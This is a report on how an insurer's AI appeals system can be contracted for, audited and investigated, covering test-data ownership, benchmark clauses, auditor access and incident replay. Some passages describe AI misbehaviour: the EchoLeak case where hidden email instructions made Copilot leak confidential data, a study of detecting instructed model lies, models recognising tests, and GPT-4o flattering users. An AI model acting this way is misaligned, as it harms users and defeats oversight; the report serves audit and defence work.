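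OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on business customers' content unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let customers opt in by changing a setting, so the insurer should check that no employee has done so. These promises may not cover feedback. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let it use customers' feedback without restriction, and Anthropic may also use any feedback it receives. If the insurer reports a fault by sending ten failed appeals with the correct answers, the provider might treat them as feedback. Describing the fault with an invented example would be safer.

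Retention terms protect privacy better than they support portability. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer's right to use the service ended immediately on termination, and OpenAI then deleted the customer's content within 30 days, with some exceptions. The agreement set no period for the customer to retrieve its records first. OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026 also don't guarantee that content stored in a beta service won't be lost.

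A provider may keep data for longer than a customer wants. Anthropic may retain inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models" and review them for safety, even if it has otherwise agreed to keep nothing. An insurer that chose Anthropic because of a zero-retention agreement should check whether a new model is a Covered Model before testing it on real medical notes.

### DeWitt clauses and limits on testing

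Database companies were restricting the publication of performance tests long before the current AI industry existed. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) traces the practice to 1982, when David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill tested several databases and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of his department and demanded that DeWitt be fired. The university refused, but most database vendors, though not IBM, soon added a clause to their licenses that prohibited customers from publishing test results. It became known as a DeWitt clause.

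Contract clauses that restrict publishing test results have outlasted their original purpose. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using wording that prohibited customers from publishing reviews or test results without the company's consent. The court found the wording deceptive, so the ruling does not settle whether a plainly worded clause is enforceable.

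Some vendors have since dropped their DeWitt clauses. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) announced that it was removing its clause and urged others to do the same. Small Datum (2021) explains that Databricks adopted a reciprocal clause instead, so anyone who publishes tests of its product must let Databricks publish tests of theirs. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* later announced a similar change at the database company PlanetScale and noted that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests. For example, Google Maps requires written consent before a customer publishes benchmark results, according to ConductAtlas.

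Neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms include a clause of this kind in their lists of restrictions. Other clauses could still restrict testing or publication. OpenAI prohibited customers from bypassing safety measures, which red teaming does on purpose, and neither side could make public statements about their relationship without written permission. An insurer that wanted to publish a score and name the model behind it would have been wise to ask for permission first.

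Cloud companies have stricter rules, which matter to an insurer that rents a model through a cloud platform. AWS lets customers run and publish benchmarks, but anyone who performs or discloses one must give AWS all the information needed to replicate it. Taken literally, this rule would require the insurer to hand over its secret test items, including medical details, even if it published nothing. The insurer could argue that it is testing its own appeals system and not AWS's service. That argument is good for a test of the finished system but weaker for a comparison of two models on AWS's platform, so the insurer would do better to get a written exception.

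Google Cloud's terms let a customer run benchmarks itself but not "permit a third party" to do so. The clause also bars customers from testing on behalf of a large rival cloud provider, so Google may mainly have wanted to prevent hostile marketing. But as written, the clause could stop the insurer from hiring a testing firm, so the insurer should get Google to confirm that hiring one is allowed.

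Previews of new models are the most restricted. AWS owns any observations that customers send it about a preview and treats all information about the preview as its own confidential information, so the insurer might not be able to show the results to an auditor. AWS and Google Cloud both advise against using previews for sensitive or personal data. An insurer that wants to try a model before its general release therefore needs a second, smaller set of invented appeals.

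### FrontierMath

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how much can depend on the contract behind a test set. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024 with hundreds of difficult, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

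Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the project at about the same time, in a revision of its paper. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many contributors had not known about it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

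OpenAI still owned the original problems after the dispute, but Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 of them so that it could check OpenAI's models independently. Epoch also began to disclose the arrangement alongside its results. In April 2025 it tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI's own test had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems, so the gap between the two scores isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

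Clients normally own the work they commission, and the insurer would want to own any test items a firm wrote for it. FrontierMath was a problem because its owner was also the company being tested, and readers of the score didn't know that. When the insurer commissions items, it should put the ban on training in writing, list everyone who may see the answers, and let the firm disclose who paid.

### What the EU Data Act covers

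The EU's Data Act is the strongest general law on moving data between cloud services. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 to "data processing services", a term that covers most software customers rent over the internet. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the data available for at least another 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching.

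The customer can take its "exportable data", which the Act defines as the input and output data, including metadata, generated directly or indirectly by the customer's use of the service. The definition excludes the intellectual property and trade secrets of the provider or of third parties. The customer can also take "digital assets", such as applications, that it has a right to use independently of the contract.

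The Act doesn't mention AI tests, but these general definitions fit most of a suite on a hosted evaluation platform. The 400 appeals are input data. The replies, scores, settings and dates of each run are very likely output data or metadata. Graders the insurer wrote should qualify as input data or digital assets. The vendor's ready-made measures probably don't, so the insurer could take the scores they produced but not the measures needed to reproduce them. It also couldn't take the model behind an LLM judge.

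The switching rules exclude services offered for a limited time for testing and evaluation, so Google Cloud disclaims any switching duties for its previews. The rules probably also don't cover a testing firm that runs the suite on its own platform and delivers a report, because the insurer is then buying expert work rather than computing services. They are also designed for a customer who decides to leave rather than a vendor that closes. The two-month notice period would have been little use to Humanloop's customers, who had 26 days to export their records.

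Another part of the Act may help with closures. It covers data terms that one business imposes on another without negotiation. The Act presumes such a term unfair if it stops the second business from getting a copy of data that business provided or generated, or if it lets the first business end the contract at unreasonably short notice. An unfair term does not bind the business it was imposed on. This protection would help little if the first business had already switched off its servers.

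AWS's terms now include an EU Data Act addendum and a separate switching addendum for eligible UK customers. A US insurer with no business in Europe generally does not benefit from the Act, though some vendors may offer all customers the export tools they had to build for European ones.

### Public procurement and model clauses

Public agencies can get stronger contract terms because they buy on a large scale and follow common rules. Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, directs US federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against lock-in through terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear licensing. Under the memorandum, vendors may not use an agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent.

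The government's rights in test records depend on the kind of purchase. Under the standard federal data-rights clause, the government gets broad rights in data first produced under the contract, which would normally include a commissioned test report. But agencies usually buy commercial software on the vendor's own terms. Anthropic classifies its services as commercial items, and an agency that wants further rights has to negotiate a written addendum. The agency's buyers therefore have to know before they sign that they need the graders and item-level results.

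A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, most recently in 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses distinguish the public body's data sets from the supplier's and give the public body rights to audit the system. The Commission has also had experts draft standard clauses for cloud contracts, including terms on switching and exit. Both sets of clauses are voluntary, and a private insurer can borrow from them.

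The contract is a deployer's main chance to set requirements for a system it buys. ForHumanity, a US charity that writes audit criteria for AI, calls for deployers' technical experts to work with their purchasing departments on these requirements in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*. That seems especially sensible for test records, because a purchasing officer who has never run an evaluation is unlikely to ask for item-level results.

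### Five terms for a deployer's contract

In plain words, the insurer would need terms like these from its provider, platform or testing firm.

1. Ownership. The customer owns its test items, marking rules and settings, and the records of every run, including each output and score. The vendor transfers any rights it has in them and keeps its own software and general methods.
2. Export. The vendor will supply a complete copy in a documented format whenever the customer asks, and for at least 90 days after the contract ends or the service closes. It will then delete its copies and confirm this in writing.
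3. Testing. The customer may test the system in the form in which it uses it, and may hire a contractor to do so under a duty of confidentiality.
4. Disclosure. The customer may show the results to its auditors, regulators and courts, and to people affected by a decision. It may publish them after giving the vendor 30 days to point out errors.
5. Secrecy. The vendor will not use the test items or the results to train, adjust or choose models, and will limit which of its staff can see them.

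Providers have real reasons, including trade secrets, to limit some ownership and export rights. A testing vendor may have spent years developing its ready-made measures, and a model provider may not want customers to read a model's full reasoning. The vendor can reasonably list such components and withhold them, but it shouldn't withhold scores or information about which model version produced them.

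A published attack that makes the insurer's system reveal medical notes may also work on other customers' systems, and a badly designed test can overload a service. The contract can therefore set separate rules for simulated attacks and delay publication until the provider has had time to fix the fault. These security risks don't justify keeping the result from a regulator.

Providers also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of another model. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks". Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Running 400 appeals five times produces only 2,000 replies on a narrow subject, which would be of little use to a competitor.

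This concern is about what the insurer may do with outputs it owns. A ban on training competing models would hardly affect the insurer, but it should ask for an exception for graders. It may want to train a small one on old replies and its reviewers' verdicts, so that its tests no longer depend on a rented judge model. OpenAI used to allow customers to train models that classify or organise data, provided they didn't distribute them, and a similar sentence in a new contract would make clear that the insurer may train a grader.

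## What would it change for third-party auditors?

With contract terms like these, the insurer could let an outside auditor examine its system without first asking the model provider. Today an auditor usually depends on the provider for any access beyond what the public has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such access typically comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

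### Two audits of the same system

Suppose two auditors examine the insurer's appeals system. One gets its access from the model provider and the other from the insurer.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that a provider can give an auditor. Black-box access lets the auditor ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words or some of the numbers that pass between its layers. White-box access shows the auditor all the internals and lets them train the model further to see what else it can do. The provider can also switch off safety filters, describe the training data and share its own test results.

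An auditor with that access can look for abilities that the filters normally hide, such as helping with a cyberattack. But it can't find out how often the insurer's system refuses valid appeals, because it doesn't have the policies or medical notes and never meets the employees who confirm the system's recommendations. It may also have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

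The insurer's auditor starts with the 400 appeals, the results of every earlier run, the production log and a working copy of the system. The auditor can rerun the suite, draw its own sample of appeals from the log, and change one fact in an appeal, such as the customer's address, to see whether the recommendation changes. It can also watch the employees at work.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of broad outside review on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. They combined interviews with a check of the data, models and results, and found problems specific to each system. The evidence is early, from two trials and six expert interviews, but it suggests that outsiders can do this work inside quite different organisations.

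| Question | Audit through the provider | Audit through the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system refuse valid appeals? | Can't tell without the appeals and policies | Can estimate it, within sampling error |
| Does it treat some groups of customers worse? | Can test only invented cases | Can estimate it, if the insurer knows the groups |
| Do employees catch bad recommendations? | Can't tell | Can tell from logs and observation |
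| Could the model help with serious crimes? | Can test this with the filters off | Can barely test this |
| Did test items get into the training data? | Can check, if the provider opens the data | Can look only for indirect signs |
| Why does the model make a certain error? | Can sometimes tell from the internals | Can tell if the fault is in the insurer's documents or instructions |

The insurer's auditor sees only the commercial version of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that filters can hide a commercial model's capabilities, and that request limits may leave an auditor with too little data. The filters matter less for an audit of appeals, since real appeals pass through the same filters. An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines can also show an auditor the model's internals, though usually not its training data.

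*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls what the developer knows "upstream" information and what deployers and users know "downstream" information. Often nobody collects the downstream information. A deployer may also have given a vendor control of its data. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible, complete and timely records, which delayed later audits. An insurer whose records exist only on a vendor's platform could have the same problem.

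The same paper recommends that laws on independent evaluation require developers to share upstream information with whoever evaluates a deployed system. The insurer would then receive the findings about its own system but not the provider's trade secrets. If important information is still missing, the auditor should be free to report that the evidence is insufficient, so nobody can pass an audit by withholding it.

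A large advantage of the provider route is that a single audit of a model can help thousands of deployers, while an audit of the insurer's system mainly helps the insurer and its customers. But the two audits test different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. An assessment could do all of this for a model without testing it on insurance appeals. The insurer should therefore read any published audit of the model and spend its own money on tests that require its own data.

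### How much access does an auditor need?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the value of access to a model's internals depends heavily on the question, so an audit through the insurer may not always be second best.

The researchers simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that take in whatever an auditor could see and produce an answer to the audit question. For each of three tasks, they varied model access, the number of queries and computing power together, and compared the probes' answers with the known truth. Access ranged from only the final answer, to the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the model's hidden layers. The size of the probe represented computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to separate real effects from luck.

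In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers had trained the models, 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes), to have gaps of many sizes. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries.

The manipulation task simulated a dishonest developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's decision but kept its apparent confidence about the same. The probe had to distinguish the swapped answers from the honest ones.

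For lie detection, the probe examined replies from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

The manipulation and lie-detection results are in AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

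| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more computing power | Effect of more model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in average error) | 0.04 to 0.10, with medium or large probes | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Swapped answers (AUROC) | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes | From 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies (gain in AUROC) | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 replies | 0.13 from the first hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one |

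An auditor can measure a fairness gap from the model's outputs alone, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them. A swapped answer is harder to detect because it is a plausible answer to another question. Probes given only the final decision did no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had.

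More of one resource could partly make up for less of another. In lie detection, 3,000 replies without any hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 replies with one hidden layer. Using both the 3,000 replies and the hidden layer gave 0.98. But an auditor with deep access could still be confident in a wrong result, because the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, and extra data sometimes made them worse.

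These results favour deployer-held data for questions about fairness. Suppose the system recommends refusing 40% of appeals from one group of customers and 35% from another. With 200 appeals from each group, the margin of error on that five-point gap is about 9.5 points either way, so the auditor could not tell whether a gap exists. With 5,000 from each group, the margin is about 1.9 points. The insurer's suite is too small to measure the gap that precisely, but its production log is large enough, and the provider can't supply anything similar.

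The auditor would still have to explain the gap, since one group may send in weaker appeals. It could have reviewers decide a random sample of each group's appeals, then compare how often the system refused valid ones. It would also need to know who belongs to which group. Many insurers don't record their customers' race, and an estimate from names and addresses will put some people in the wrong group.

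The insurer's auditor is poorly placed to detect swapped answers but well placed to prevent them. It can mix its test appeals with the day's real ones, so that the provider can't easily tell which answers are worth improving. Realistic appeals should also reduce a related problem that Goyal and colleagues mention, that a model may recognise a test. To guard against swaps by the insurer as well, the auditor has to choose some of the appeals itself and record the answers as they arrive.

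The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to real audits, because the classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks used only five input features and synthetic data, and a better method than these probes might do more with the same resources. The ranking for fairness is easier to trust because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues reasonably conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

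### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

A hospital's own records showed serious weaknesses in an AI system it had bought, years before language models became common. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although few outsiders had tested it.

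*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared scores from Epic's model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 67% of sepsis cases. Doctors would have noticed many of the 843 without the model. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

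The definition of success accounted for part of the difference from Epic's figures. When the team instead measured how well the model predicted sepsis beginning within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76. Epic objected that the team had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer should before using it. The objection is fair, but it implies that a hospital could not predict the model's performance from Epic's own figures.

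The team worked for the hospital, so they were not strictly third-party auditors, but they were independent of Epic. They needed the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, not its code or training data. A later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), used the timing of events in about 77,000 patients' records to find out why the model could look better than it was. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

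Epic revised the model in 2022 and began to recommend that hospitals first train it on their own patients. Local testing has since become common, though far from universal. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks, which suggests that owning the data isn't enough without staff who have time to analyse it.

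The insurer would have a harder job than Michigan did, because a patient's later records usually show whether sepsis developed, while no later event shows whether an appeal deserved to succeed. Reviewers have to judge each appeal, and an auditor should measure how often two reviewers disagree before concluding that the system made a mistake.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used.

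The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the result.

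The deployer's data matters under the city's rules. An auditor should normally use records of real decisions, and an employer may rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can still hide a serious disparity at one employer. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and nine of them advance 30% of both. The tenth advances 30% of men but only 15% of women. Its ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5, while the pooled ratio is 0.95. Since the tenth employer contributed data, it could still publish the pooled ratio. An insurer that relied on a vendor's audit of all the vendor's customers would face the same problem, so it should always ask for its own figures.

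*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool fits that description. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

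The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that many ignored it. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints about such tools, which is unsurprising if candidates don't know an employer used one.

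Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. A deployer that already held complete records in a common format could remove much of that difficulty. This would not close the loophole in the definition, and an employer could still choose not to examine its impact ratios.

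### Are compliance records valid evidence?

Auditors may not be able to answer their questions with the records that a law makes deployers keep. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* makes this point with examples from self-driving cars. California had companies report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving. The companies chose their own routes, vehicles and conditions, so a low count could mean that the car drove well or that the route was easy. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, and several reports may describe the same crash.

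The paper describes several ways records can fail to match a claim, and all of them could affect the insurer. Suppose its regulator asks every insurer how many refusals an outside reviewer later reversed.

- The figure may measure the wrong thing. A reversal can follow from new medical evidence that the system never had.
- It may ignore how many chances there were to fail. An insurer with 60 reversals in 20,000 appeals has a lower rate than one with 30 in 5,000.
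- The cases may differ. One insurer may handle mostly dental claims and another mostly cancer treatment.
- The records may be incomplete. Customers who give up after a wrongful refusal never appear in the count.
- The organisation under examination may control the definitions, for example by deciding what counts as a reversal.

As a remedy, the paper proposes an evaluation contract, which is a specification rather than a legal agreement. The evaluator starts with the claim, then specifies what must be measured, over which cases, against which comparison and with whose access. A study of 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo rides came closer to this standard than the public reports, because it measured crashes relative to distance driven and compared them with those of human drivers. But the study depended on data from Waymo, so the best-informed evaluator was not the most independent one.

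The most useful step for the insurer would be to review a random sample of ordinary decisions as well as the disputed ones. Suppose the system recommends upholding 2,000 refusals in a month. The auditor picks 200 of them at random, and reviewers who don't know the system's recommendation decide each appeal afresh. If they find 12 wrongful refusals, the estimated rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%. That means about 70 to 200 customers were wronged, even if only a handful complained. A year of such samples would narrow the margin of error to about one percentage point either way.

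The insurer has to plan this before the system goes live, so that it stores the documents the system received and its advice. With these steps, the records kept for a regulator could also support a sound evaluation. The evaluation contract is still a proposal that its designers have not tested, but random sampling and blind review are old and reliable methods.

### Conditions for a credible audit

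Even with good records, an audit can be poor, because whoever gives the auditor access can restrict how the auditor uses it. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators need enough technical access to send any query at least, and ideally to inspect the system's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

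The insurer could meet most of these conditions for its own system. The auditor should start with the 400 appeals but be free to add others, because an insurer that has tuned its system on those appeals for two years will do well on them. Most of the computing cost is for calls to the model. If each appeal costs 50 cents, running 3,000 appeals five times would cost $7,500, which is affordable if the contract specifies who pays.

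*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules, such as an employment check that misses recent jobs and pending job offers. The paper also argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation, a risk that Transluce's hope of returning to OpenAI already illustrated. Deployers have the same power over the auditors they hire, but there are far more deployers, so an auditor that loses one insurer as a client can work for another.

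Adan and colleagues examined who designed the evaluations in twelve African projects and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind them. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The evidence comes from public documents on a few projects, but the reasoning applies to the insurer. Even if it owns every appeal in the suite, the provider can close its account or withdraw the model version during an audit. The insurer therefore needs a contractual right to keep testing until the audit ends.

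The auditor's notes need protection too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, lists security measures such as company-managed devices and limits on off-site copies, but warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. An insurer also has good reason to keep medical files on its own machines, but it could let the auditor take away a list of item numbers, scores and conclusions, without medical details, so that nobody could later change the results unnoticed.

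The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what kind of access they have. Readers need that disclosure to judge how far to rely on a report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves.

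| Level | Duration | Access | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Partial view of the internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
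| AAL-3 | Several years | All internals, continuous monitoring, any document or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought both possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They warned that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks.

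The levels don't fit deployers directly, but the same steps make sense for them. In a basic audit, the auditor would rerun the insurer's suite and accept the insurer's description of the system. In a stronger one, the auditor would repeat some old runs, draw new appeals from the log, interview employees and confirm that the tested version is the one used with customers. In the strongest, the auditor could monitor the log continuously. The insurer could offer even this without the provider's help, and probably for much less than the estimates in the table, because it concerns one system and most of the data already exists. Even after the strongest audit, the auditor would know little about the model inside the system.

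### Legal protection for testers

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour. This is a promise, in a contract or a law, not to punish people for testing if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop at the university, reports a similar call for legal protection.

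An auditor invited by the insurer already has part of this protection because it has the insurer's permission to use the system, but it still lacks the provider's permission. A simulated attack on the appeals system could break the provider's ban on bypassing safety measures or trigger automatic abuse detection. The provider might then suspend the insurer's account, which would stop real customers' appeals as well as the test. The insurer can reduce this risk by using a separate account for testing and getting the provider's written promise not to suspend or sue over agreed tests.

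The auditor may need protection from the insurer as well. A company that dislikes a report could claim it reveals confidential information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that confidentiality terms never let a company suppress important findings and that an impartial authority settle disputes over access. Both terms would work in an ordinary audit contract.

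Protection should have limits, because an auditor could do harm too, for instance by leaking the medical notes. Brundage and colleagues would grant safe harbours only to auditors who follow established good practice, and would keep someone liable for damage. That seems the right balance for audits done under a contract. A journalist or patients' group that sends test appeals to see how the insurer treats them has no contract, so they would need protection in law.

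## What would it change when something goes wrong?

An auditor can choose which appeals to examine, but an incident investigator starts with one failure and works backwards to its cause. The records that could explain the failure are usually spread across several companies, some of which delete them within weeks.

Suppose one of the insurer's customers had a knee operation in March 2026. The insurer refused the claim because nobody had approved the operation in advance, and the customer appealed. The AI system recommended upholding the refusal, and an employee confirmed it. The customer then went to an outside reviewer, who pointed out that the policy had dropped the advance-approval rule in January. The insurer paid the claim and now wants to know why the system got the appeal wrong and how many other customers lost money the same way.

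### The records an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use for human error and sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the system. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information in a particular case. Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't imply that the model thinks as people do.

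One failure can involve all three kinds of cause. In the knee case, the search tool didn't filter policies by date (a system factor), the document store still held the 2025 policy (a contextual factor), and the model overlooked the date printed on it (a cognitive error). The insurer also has to find out why its employee agreed. It can't learn any of this from the refusal letter, which would read much the same whatever the cause.

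| Record | What it could show in the knee case | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The letter, claim and medical notes as the model received them | The insurer; the provider for a limited time |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and with how much reasoning | The provider; the insurer if it saved them with the reply |
| Instructions | Whether the system prompt told the model to check policy dates | The insurer or the system vendor |
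| Tool calls | What the system searched for | The insurer or the system vendor |
| Retrieved documents | The 2025 policy, where the 2026 one applied | The insurer or the system vendor |
| Output | The recommendation and draft reply | The insurer; often only the provider has the model's full reasoning |
| Human actions | The employee confirmed after 40 seconds without opening the policy | The insurer |
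| Earlier test results | Whether the system had failed similar appeals before | The insurer, a testing firm or a testing platform |
| Training and change records | Whether a recent update made the model worse at this | The provider |

Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component, with times and identifiers that link them. The insurer should save the text of each retrieved document, or an exact reference to an archived version, because a link to "the current policy" will show different wording after the next revision.

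They also describe a case in which outsiders lacked such records. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as untrusted and followed it anyway. Those errors might need different remedies, so customers can't easily judge whether the fix was adequate. The model's written reasoning would help, although it doesn't always match how the model produced its answer.

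Retention periods can also be too short. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. US health insurance customers generally have four months to request an outside review, so the AI provider may have deleted its copy of the knee appeal before anyone knew it mattered. Under a zero-retention agreement, the deployer's own log may be the only record.

Even perfect records at the insurer would leave some failures unexplained. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A deployer with a good test suite might have noticed the new behaviour within a day, but only OpenAI could trace it to the training.

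### From a rejected appeal to a permanent test

The insurer should first suspend automatic deletion of anything connected to the case and ask the provider in writing to do the same. It can then replay the appeal by sending the same input, instructions and documents to the same model version with the same settings.

A single replay proves little because the model's answers vary. Suppose the insurer replays the appeal 50 times and the model wrongly recommends refusal in 20. The estimated failure rate is 40% (95% confidence interval about 26% to 55%). The insurer then replaces the 2025 policy with the 2026 one, changes nothing else and runs another 50 replays. If the model wrongly recommends refusal in only one of these, chance does not plausibly explain the difference, and the outdated policy was the main cause. The insurer could test a possible fix the same way, by restoring the old policy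 and adding an instruction to check dates.

A fault that affects one attempt in a hundred has about a 60% chance of not appearing in fifty replays, so fifty replays without a failure wouldn't rule it out.

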